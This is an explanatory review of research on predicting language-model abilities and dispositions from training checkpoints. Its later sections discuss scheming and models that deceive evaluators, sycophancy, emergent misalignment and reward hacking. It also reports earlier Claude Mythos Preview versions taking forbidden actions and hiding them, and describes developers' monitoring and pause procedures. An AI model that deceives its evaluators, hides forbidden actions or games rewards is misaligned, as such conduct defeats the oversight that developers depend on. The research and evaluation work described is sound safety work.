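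Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a model's agreement with its own final answers was also about 0.5, and it rose only later in the run. A checkpoint 7% of the way through training therefore predicts the finished model's answers about as well as a finished model with another seed does.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs of instability in the two unstable runs. Like Elgaar and Amiri, they used statistics of the weights to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs went through the states in order, while the two unstable runs entered one state too early and later returned to a previous one. The unstable runs deviated from the stable runs' pattern long before their scores got worse.

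Among the 410-million-parameter runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run. The 99% also depends heavily on the two unstable runs. At 160 million parameters, where no run was unstable, the same method explained only 3%. The method can identify a run that is going wrong, but it can't predict which of several healthy runs will score slightly higher.

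### Why an ability can arrive at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used the same 50 runs to find when models acquired four simple abilities, such as copying a string and continuing a numbered list. A model counted as having an ability if its most probable next token was correct at the final checkpoint. The researchers then searched for the first checkpoint at which the model answered correctly.

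In the copying task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it has to supply. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful models learned it at widely scattered times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The paper plots these times but doesn't give a range. In Howe's 30 two-layer models, the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest to learn in-context copying.

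The dates also depend on the prompt, because a model can learn to handle different examples of the same task at different times. Only seven of the ten largest models could copy on every prompt tested.

The abrupt improvement came when attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could evidently use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens.

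An artificial task shows why finding these places can take so long. The model reads 16 bits, and each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The loss on an output bit stays flat until some attention heads find the right three positions, then drops suddenly. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. With 32 input bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the pattern was very simple. Raising the attention scores of the correct positions removed the plateau. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately.

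The point at which an ability appears can be random to the developer before training and still become partly predictable during the run. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, the gradients favored the relevant positions from the start, and no run succeeded early by luck. Howe's alarms also predicted much of the difference between seeds. These results don't support the idea that the search has the same chance of succeeding at every step, which would make its end impossible to predict from early signals.

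### When scores fall into two clusters

Near the point where an ability emerges, different seeds can produce two groups of models, with few in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested this on MMLU without pretraining dozens of language models. The researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy to random values, using a different seed each time. They then trained the copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

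When 5% of the training data were MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no near-zero group at 10%. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring alone didn't create it. The overall training loss formed a single cluster, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which group a model belonged to.

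In a second experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, so researchers had to use sentences for which the two rules give different answers to see which rule a model had learned. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% on these sentences, and some scored 0%. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that such clusters of scores correspond to different internal mechanisms.

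Averages are misleading when scores from different seeds form clusters. If 30% of seeds reach 90% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, although no model scores close to that. If a larger model succeeds with 60% of seeds, the median score jumps from 0% to 90% even though the chance of success has only doubled. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump or no change.

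The evidence comes from small models and from models with only a few layers reset, so it isn't clear how large the split between runs would be in a frontier model. A developer who trains a large model only once cannot find out. If the ability appears, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, since one run in 20 would succeed at that rate. A forecast made before training should therefore be a probability, and a single run isn't enough to check it.

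Training many small models with different seeds shows how often small models acquire an ability. Larger models tend to learn sooner and more reliably, so this rate will probably be too low for the large model. If the ability is harmful, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Checkpoints of the large run at least reflect the seed the developer is using. But if the developer restarts the run with different data, the new run may end up in a different cluster of outcomes for reasons unrelated to the change in data.

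Small differences between recipes can also be hard to distinguish from the variation within a single run. The 2026 study *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compared models trained with and without an initial stage on artificial text. Their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, differed by a few points, which was less than the variation between checkpoints. In five or six of 12 comparisons, the choice of checkpoints changed which recipe scored higher. The researchers therefore averaged scores over the second half of training.

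### Lowering the learning rate

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the loss falls much faster than before when developers sharply lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining. Curves fitted to earlier checkpoints do not predict this faster drop.

The drop in loss during learning-rate decay can also change the ranking of competing recipes. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Before the decay, higher learning rates gave a higher loss at every batch size. The decay then lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.18, generally by more in runs with higher learning rates, and the ranking changed. *ArchSpace* concluded that runs should be compared only after they finish their schedules.

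Even a drop of 0.09 is large at this stage. In the invented run from the section on extrapolation, the loss is 2.15 after 1,000 billion tokens. Without a decay, it would not fall by another 0.09 until training reached about 4,400 billion tokens.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a different kind of reversal. Higher learning rates gave a lower training loss at first, but lower rates eventually overtook them. For the two lowest rates, this happened well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have led the OLMo 2 team to choose the wrong rate. The team then took four runs at 300 billion tokens and lowered their learning rates to zero. Despite their earlier differences, all four ended with nearly the same loss.

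Post-training can also reverse which recipe does best. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained with learning rate decay did best before instruction tuning, but models trained at a constant learning rate did best after it. A recipe chosen by forecasting the base model's scores could therefore be the wrong one for the final model.

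### New data near the end

Developers often change the training text when they lower the learning rate. For example, the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining include synthetic math problems, worked reasoning and instructions with answers, according to Ettinger and colleagues. The table shows OLMo 2 models' scores on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and MMLU before and after a similar stage.

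| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 43.8 | 26.9 | 44.3 |
| 7B | 24.1 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| 13B | 37.3 | 75.1 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| 32B | 56.2 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

The 1B model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then midtrained on 50 billion, about 1% of the total. After midtraining, it solved nearly half of the GSM8K math problems, up from almost none, while its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday inference, rose by only two points. The midtraining data targeted math, so the size of the GSM8K gain probably has more to do with the new data than with the learning rate. The four models ranked in the same order before and after midtraining, but the 7B model's average score after midtraining was higher than the 13B model's before it.

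A curve fitted to pretraining scores can badly miss the effect of a recipe change such as midtraining. *How2Everything* (2026) tested a series of OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on writing how-to instructions. The score rose slowly from 7.1 at step 187,000 to 10.4 at the end of pretraining, at step 928,646, and was 22.3 after midtraining. Midtraining used 50 billion tokens, about as many as 12,000 pretraining steps. A straight line through the two pretraining scores would predict a gain of 0.05 points over that many steps, but the actual gain was 11.9.

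More checkpoints from before the switch wouldn't have fixed this forecast, because the fitted line describes only how the model improves on one mix of text at the learning rates used so far. It can't account for text the model hasn't read, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know what that text will be. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models whose developers started training with the best data they had and switched to a newer collection after 6.3 trillion tokens. The new collection had more math and code and included data that became available during training.

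A developer who already has the late data can try it on an early checkpoint. A 50-billion-token trial would use about 1% of the compute of a 4-trillion-token run. The developer would still need to adjust the result for the finished model, because stronger models may gain less from the data. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 1B gained 40 points, compared with 23 for the 32B model.

Changing the data doesn't always disturb existing abilities. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on 65 billion tokens of new data meant to prepare it for work as an agent, and mixed in 20% of the original pretraining text. The model's average scores on knowledge, math, code and common sense all stayed within 1.2 points of their starting values. These scores were already around 80% or higher, so they had less room to rise than GSM8K did in OLMo 2 1B. Too high a learning rate damaged general abilities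 even with the old text included.

### A preference that reverses and recovers

Some scores get worse early in training and then recover. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested whether Pythia models gave a higher probability to the correct name or to the repeated one in sentences like this. At first the models chose at random. By step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 32% of cases, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Its score later rose to nearly 100%.

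The dip comes from two processes that develop at different times. Some attention heads learn early to copy names from the text, which favors the name that occurs twice. A head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. Dahiya and Blondin put the finished version of this head into the early checkpoint. In three models of different sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the model would make by the end of training.

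All nine additional seeds tested had the same dip, with an average low of 28%. A developer who extended the curve from step 2,000 would have predicted the wrong preference, but a finished run with another seed would have shown them that the preference would recover.

### Scores that fall and stay down

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for tasks on which models get worse over pretraining. They tested eight checkpoints from each of eight sizes of Pythia, using 12 tasks where researchers had already found that larger models do worse. On eight of the tasks, the 12B model's score fell during training. On five of these, larger models' scores consistently fell more.

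In one of the five tasks, the model must finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A model that hasn't learned the quotation is unlikely to favor "fonder", so early success doesn't show that it can follow the instruction, and its score can fall simply because it learns more quotations. In another task, the model must repeat a text without correcting its mistakes. Only the 12B model got worse at this, after being among the best, so results from smaller models would not have predicted the decline.

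These results can't show how common such declines are because of how the tasks were chosen. The statistical tests also treat the 64 scores per task as independent, although they come from only eight training runs, so the results look more certain than they are.

Michaelov and Bergen compare their results with a later study by McKenzie and colleagues, which found broadly similar patterns in Anthropic models of similar sizes and also included a model with 52 billion parameters. On three tasks where Pythia showed no clear trend, scores began to fall in the 13B and 52B models. On the task of repeating mistakes, scores fell only in the 52B model, whereas Pythia's had already fallen at 12B. The size at which scores begin to fall therefore differs between model families.

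Small models can also lose abilities. In Pythia-70M, the induction score that Howe measured fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. In PolyPythias, benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. This happened across ten seeds per size, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Van der Wal and colleagues connect it to saturation, in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for its output layer. Nobody has tested whether saturation also explains the drop in Pythia-70M's induction score.

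A decline can also come from training on the same text too many times. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a small model trained for ten passes over 10 million tokens of dialogue. Its score on one grammar test rose until the third pass and then fell. Most large runs repeat their data far less, so the result may not apply to them.

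## Whether alignment-relevant dispositions can be seen coming

A model that has lost an ability fails the test for it. A disposition can change while the model's abilities stay the same, which makes it harder to measure and to forecast. The disposition that worries safety researchers most is deceiving evaluators, which means behaving well while developers are testing a model and differently afterwards. The case for predicting it during pretraining has four premises:

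1. To deceive its evaluators, a model needs certain abilities and knowledge.
2. Models acquire these in a stable order.
3. Developers can measure them early in training.
4. What a base model tends to do survives post-training.

If all four premises hold, a developer could track the prerequisites during pretraining, measure what the base model tends to do, and predict how the finished model will behave. With only the first three, the developer could predict that a model would be able to deceive its evaluators, but not whether it would do so.

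### What deception requires

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith analyzes models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model must have situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a model in training and roughly how training works. It must also have goals that extend beyond the period of behavior that training rewards, and seek high reward as a means to those goals. Developers can test for situational awareness because it is a form of knowledge. But a long-term goal is itself a disposition, so abilities and knowledge are only part of what deception requires.

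*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests testing for situational awareness because methods for detecting deception directly are not yet reliable enough. It cites tests by Laine and colleagues (2024), one of which checks whether a model can tell an internal evaluation from real use. A model that can't tell them apart can't reliably limit its bad behavior to real use. A high score is less informative, because knowledge about AI systems has many harmless uses. Similarly, Howe's first alarm for in-context copying failed because the component it tracked also formed in models that used it for something else.

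For situational awareness, the second and third premises are largely untested. Different models learn simple skills in a broadly similar order, but nobody seems to have followed situational awareness across pretraining checkpoints, so its place in that order is unknown. It would also be hard to measure early in pretraining, when a model may fail the questions simply because it doesn't understand them.

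### Goals first or awareness first

Carlsmith considers both orders in which a model could acquire long-term goals and situational awareness. If the goals come first, developers have time to find and remove unwanted ones before the model is able to hide them. If situational awareness comes first, a model could start hiding an unwanted goal as soon as it forms. The second order seems more likely for language models, because their pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, while most training to pursue goals comes later. Situational awareness would then be an early warning, but developers could infer little from it about when, or whether, a dangerous goal will follow.

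In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that deception could arise whether training is highly path dependent or not. If it is, small early differences lead to different kinds of finished model, and it matters whether a model first learns good goals or first learns how training works. With low path dependence, training ends in roughly the same place by any route, so the outcome depends on which solutions training favors overall.

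If path dependence is high, the best basis for a forecast is early checkpoints of the run in question, because other runs may turn out differently, but if it is low, a finished run with the same recipe is a good guide. Two experiments that compared random seeds give mixed evidence about path dependence, and neither measured goals. Benchmark scores hardly differed between Pythia seeds, but small models that learned to form questions split into groups that followed different rules.

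Developmental interpretability, a research program that Hoogland and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for turning points in training, mainly with the local learning coefficient. In principle, this could reveal that something important had changed even if nobody had thought to test for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a turning point before it happened.

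Two further objections apply to dispositions in particular. The first is that a change in the coefficient doesn't show what the model has learned, though supporters can reply that a developer with hundreds of checkpoints still benefits from knowing which ones to examine. The second is that a dangerous tendency might develop gradually, without any turning point, and this is harder to answer without an experiment that follows a known disposition as it forms.

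### Traits that a model can represent

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide the best evidence that something related to dispositions is measurable early. They followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about a character with the trait and a character with the opposite trait. A judge model removed incoherent texts and texts that didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of texts:

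v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

Adding a multiple of this vector to a model's activations while it generates text should strengthen the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors pointed in a different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but could still strengthen the same traits in the finished Instruct model.

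A model needs to represent evil characters to predict the text of novels, so steering vectors for evil would presumably appear in every run, including runs that produce harmless models. They are evidence that a model can express a trait when pushed to, but in one comparison the unsteered model's answers scored only about 1.5 out of 100 for evil.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. But a forecast of a disposition has to predict how strongly the model shows the trait by default. In Olmo 3, the vectors for evil and sycophancy lost much of their effect during preference optimization, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Apertus 8B, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens, a span that covers most of pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished model.

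### Bias before and after post-training

Researchers have measured social bias for years, but mostly in finished models. In the original Pythia study, Biderman and colleagues reran segments of pretraining with altered pronoun frequencies to see how the training text affects gender bias. This experiment tested a cause of bias but did not use an early checkpoint's bias score to forecast later bias. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues complain that research on gender bias has yet to build on this work.

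Two studies of Olmo 3 7B give different impressions of how much post-training matters. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identified 500 neurons associated with social bias and found that their distribution changed very little across eight post-training checkpoints. It infers that models learn these patterns mostly during pretraining, but the evidence is indirect because the study examined no pretraining checkpoints, although Olmo 3's are public.

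*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in the model's answers instead. Bias was 17.8% in the pretrained model, about 36% after finetuning on example conversations and about 52% at the end of post-training. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. The pretrained model received its questions in a different format, which may explain some of the first increase, but bias also grew between the later stages. The two studies measure different biases, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a stable pattern inside the network is weak evidence of stable behavior.

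### Sycophancy in 741 checkpoints

Sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to please a user, has the most detailed record. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, from base models to released ones. Every base model shifted its answer toward a claim made in the prompt. The tendency to give up a stated answer after an objection was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. A developer who tested a base model only for this second tendency would have underestimated how sycophantic the model would be after post-training.

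Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test begins with a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is

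S = (rate of changed verdicts after an opposing opinion) − (rate after a neutral remark).

The neutral remark is important because weak models often change their verdict even without pressure. Olmo 3 7B did so in 46% of cases at the end of its first pretraining stage.

Unlike Yao and colleagues, Huang and Cai found that most models already gave in to pressure before post-training. This may be because a base model more readily abandons a verdict that someone else wrote for it. The timing depended on the training data. In Olmo 3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instructions entered the data. In Apertus 8B, it was only 0.10 in the base model and rose to 0.27 during finetuning on conversations. The K2-Horizon models gave in from their first available checkpoint. A curve fitted to Olmo 3's pretraining scores would not have predicted its jump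 in midtraining, just as curves fitted before midtraining fail to predict sudden gains in math.

The fully pretrained base model gives a rough idea of how sycophantic the finished model will be. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in sycophancy between the two was 0.11, so a developer who predicted no change would have been within 0.11 for about half of the models.

Predicting which questions a model will give in on is much harder. For each question, Huang and Cai recorded how much pressure changed the verdict. They then measured how much this record from an earlier checkpoint improved a prediction of the finished model's record:

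I = 1 − E(answers without pressure + effects of pressure) / E(answers without pressure),

where E is the squared prediction error. A value of 0.03 means that knowing the effects of pressure on the earlier checkpoint removes 3% of the error that remains after using its answers without pressure. That was the median for base models. Of 405 comparisons between a pretraining checkpoint and a finished model, 403 came out below 0.10. Checkpoints after preference optimization usually reached 0.78 to 0.97.

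Even these low values may overstate how useful early checkpoints are for prediction. Huang and Cai fitted each prediction using the finished model's results on four fifths of the questions, then tested it on the remaining fifth. A developer in the middle of pretraining has no finished model to fit to. But the measure also excludes any information about the finished model in an early checkpoint's ordinary answers, so low values don't show that the checkpoint is useless.

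How a model was post-trained made a large difference. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the remaining error, while another team's model trained from the same base removed only 19%. But when developers trained the Olmo 3 7B base model by reinforcement learning without first finetuning it on conversations, the base model removed 33% to 94%. The fourth premise may therefore hold for only some kinds of post-training.

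No published study appears to have forecast a disposition from an early pretraining checkpoint and then scored the forecast on the finished model. Huang and Cai come closest, but they made their predictions after all the models existed. Barez and colleagues call the forecasting of safety-relevant transitions underdeveloped.

### Pretraining on texts about AI

Another way to test whether a base model's tendencies survive post-training is to change them deliberately and then post-train the model in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying the text about AI in the training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

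The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent machines (9.3% of the pretraining data) and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. The third and fourth were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems take a misaligned action in the third model's synthetic documents and an aligned one in the fourth's.

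Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the article-based scenarios but not the textbook-based ones, which therefore test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

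| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The effect of misaligned examples is less clear. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so a rate of 51% could mean the model had no preference. The results are stronger evidence that pretraining can create an aligned tendency than that it created a misaligned one.

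### Before and after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Under a system prompt with instructions to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, and the unfiltered model on 34%. A large difference from pretraining thus remained after post-training, which supports the fourth premise.

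Post-training partly changed the ranking of the models. The model trained with misaligned examples had the highest misalignment rate before post-training but a lower rate than the unfiltered model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on text about bad behavior can make the behavior easier for post-training to target, and they cite similar findings about toxic text. The model trained with aligned examples became slightly more misaligned during post-training, possibly because the safety data used in that stage concerned misuse by people, such as requests for toxic content, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model.

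Adding the synthetic documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. One model finished pretraining and midtraining on unfiltered text, then was trained on another billion tokens, half of them from aligned examples. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples from the start. In base models, late examples had a larger effect than early ones.

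The success of late additions is a serious problem for forecasts from early checkpoints. The unfiltered model and the late variant were identical until the last 1% of base training, so any earlier checkpoint would have given the same forecast for both, yet they ended up with very different rates. Tendencies could also change direction without an obvious cause. The model with misaligned examples seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, even though its training data still included those examples.

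Each condition had only one seed, because a single run took about 20,000 processor-hours. Differences of a few points, such as the one between 45% and 51%, could therefore be due to chance, but the drop to 9% is much less likely to be. The questions were simple choices between two options, and Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or models capable of sophisticated deception.

### An attitude to animals that fades

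Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that later training can quickly erase a new tendency. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 synthetic documents that present concern for animals as part of good decision-making and, for comparison, another copy on questions and answers with similar content. They then trained both copies on instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

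| Unrelated instruction samples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents lost most of its lead within the first 2,500 samples, and after 5,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Its initial lead may be partly due to training on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Still, a forecast based on the score of 76.8% would have been far too high after brief ordinary finetuning.

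Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they started from the base version of Llama in another experiment, instruction tuning still greatly reduced the scores, although reinforcement learning did not. The amount of text may matter more, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while even the late variants of Tice and colleagues were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text.

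### Narrow finetuning

A small amount of later training can also make a well-behaved model broadly misaligned. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model finetuned to write code with hidden security flaws. When a user asked it an ordinary question about daily life, it suggested self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation is that becoming broadly misaligned takes smaller weight changes than learning to misbehave only in code.

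Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on aligned examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, although the tendencies from pretraining did survive further training on harmless data. The fourth premise therefore needs a condition. A base model's tendencies may survive post-training if later training doesn't push strongly in another direction. A developer in the middle of pretraining often doesn't know what the later training will be, and customers may finetune the model again after release.

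Early checkpoints of the finetuning run can be misleading too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment typically develops only after a model has learned 75% to 100% of the new task. In five of seven cases with two large open models, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment completely. A developer who tested the model when it had learned half the task could easily have concluded that the finetuning was safe.

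Forecasts that account for later training look more promising. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster predicts whether finetuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of failure. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and the forecaster did well above chance without running the model. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that predicted reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well while the quality of its answers falls. The study used measurements from earlier in the same reinforcement learning run, such as how far the model had drifted and how varied its outputs were. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the method ranked them correctly 82% of the time. Both kinds of forecast concern changes after pretraining, so they could help a developer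 choose data or stop a later stage, but they can't warn of a disposition while the base model is still in training.

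## Testing unfinished models and deciding what to do

Developers already test unfinished models and act on the results, although nobody has yet shown that an early checkpoint can predict a disposition. The unfinished models they describe seem to come mostly from post-training, much later than the checkpoints researchers use for forecasting.

### What developers test now

Frontier safety policies are the rules that AI companies set themselves for managing severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that they typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

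In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it tests several snapshots of a model and bases its final judgment on both the release candidates and the trends during training. It describes the snapshots only as coming from "various points during the training process". Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wide access to an early version. That version had probably undergone some post-training, since employees used it for their work.

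The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions of the model very occasionally took forbidden actions and tried to hide them, and that Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version. When monitoring coding transcripts, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million. At that rate, a 10,000-task test would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This model had evidently finished pretraining too.

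The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. If staff can't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

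Requiring evidence before a run can proceed resembles requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea before deployment, but the specific measures it lists concern reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use, not pretraining checkpoints. In its Frontier Governance Framework (2026), OpenAI applies its formal risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

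### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. It tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack on its own. In the first evaluation, AISI reported success on one range. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) then reported that a newer checkpoint completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

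Three successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of a difference. If the earlier version failed ten times on the same range, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives broader evidence from an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On this index, the version released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. Some skeptics had concluded from the early version that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

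Neither AISI nor Epoch AI says what stage of training the two versions had reached. Both could carry out long attacks as agents, so they had probably been through some post-training. If so, even a test late in development can substantially underestimate the released model's abilities.

### Getting a base model to act

Pretraining checkpoints are hard to test for agentic abilities. An agent works through a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Standard scaffolds are built for models that can follow instructions, write commands in a fixed format and sustain a long exchange. A pretraining checkpoint is a base model, which only continues text, so it may fail because of the format even if it could do the task. Finetuning every checkpoint first would take more compute and change the model being tested.

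*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASAP, a method that formats the task as a log of thoughts, commands and results for the model to continue. The model writes the next thought and command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the log, and the model continues from there.

In addition, the log opens with three steps from another model's attempt at the same task. These steps show the format and may point to relevant files, but the researchers checked that they don't reveal the solution. The model gets one hint if it submits before changing any files or repeats a command. If it makes the same mistake again, the attempt ends.

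The presentation strongly affects the score. On 100 software tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with this format, 24% without the three opening steps, and 4% when the log was in JSON, a stricter data format. A developer who had tried only JSON would have greatly underestimated the model, so a low score from a base model is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Nine checkpoints of one model

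Qin and colleagues used ASAP on nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model. They tested the checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that require fixing problems in real software, with eight attempts per task. All nine came from five stages before post-training. Qin and colleagues count these stages as pretraining, although the later ones resemble what other developers call midtraining. The table compares the last third of each of the first four stages on these tasks and on conventional tests of knowledge, math, reasoning and code.

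| Stage | What the model trained on | Change in tasks solved (points) | Change on conventional tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Selected text with questions and instructions, at a falling learning rate | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | First records of agents at work, longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | More such records, still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

ASAP is reported to be much more sensitive than conventional tests to progress in agentic ability. The gains in stages 1 and 3 support this, but the gains in the other two stages are less certain because chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.3 points between equally good checkpoints. This estimate is based on how much a similar Qwen model's results varied between attempts.

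The share of tasks solved rose most during stage 3, from 10.15% to 27.30%, and reached only 30.65% by the end of stage 5. In the logs, different behaviors improved at different times. During stage 2, the share of turns in a readable format rose from 89% to 99%, and valid commands rose from 80% to 97%. The model had learned to operate the scaffold, but only 36% of its attempts produced a usable change to the software. In stage 3, that share rose to 64%. The model edited files on its own initiative and tested its work more often, and it got stuck repeating commands less often.

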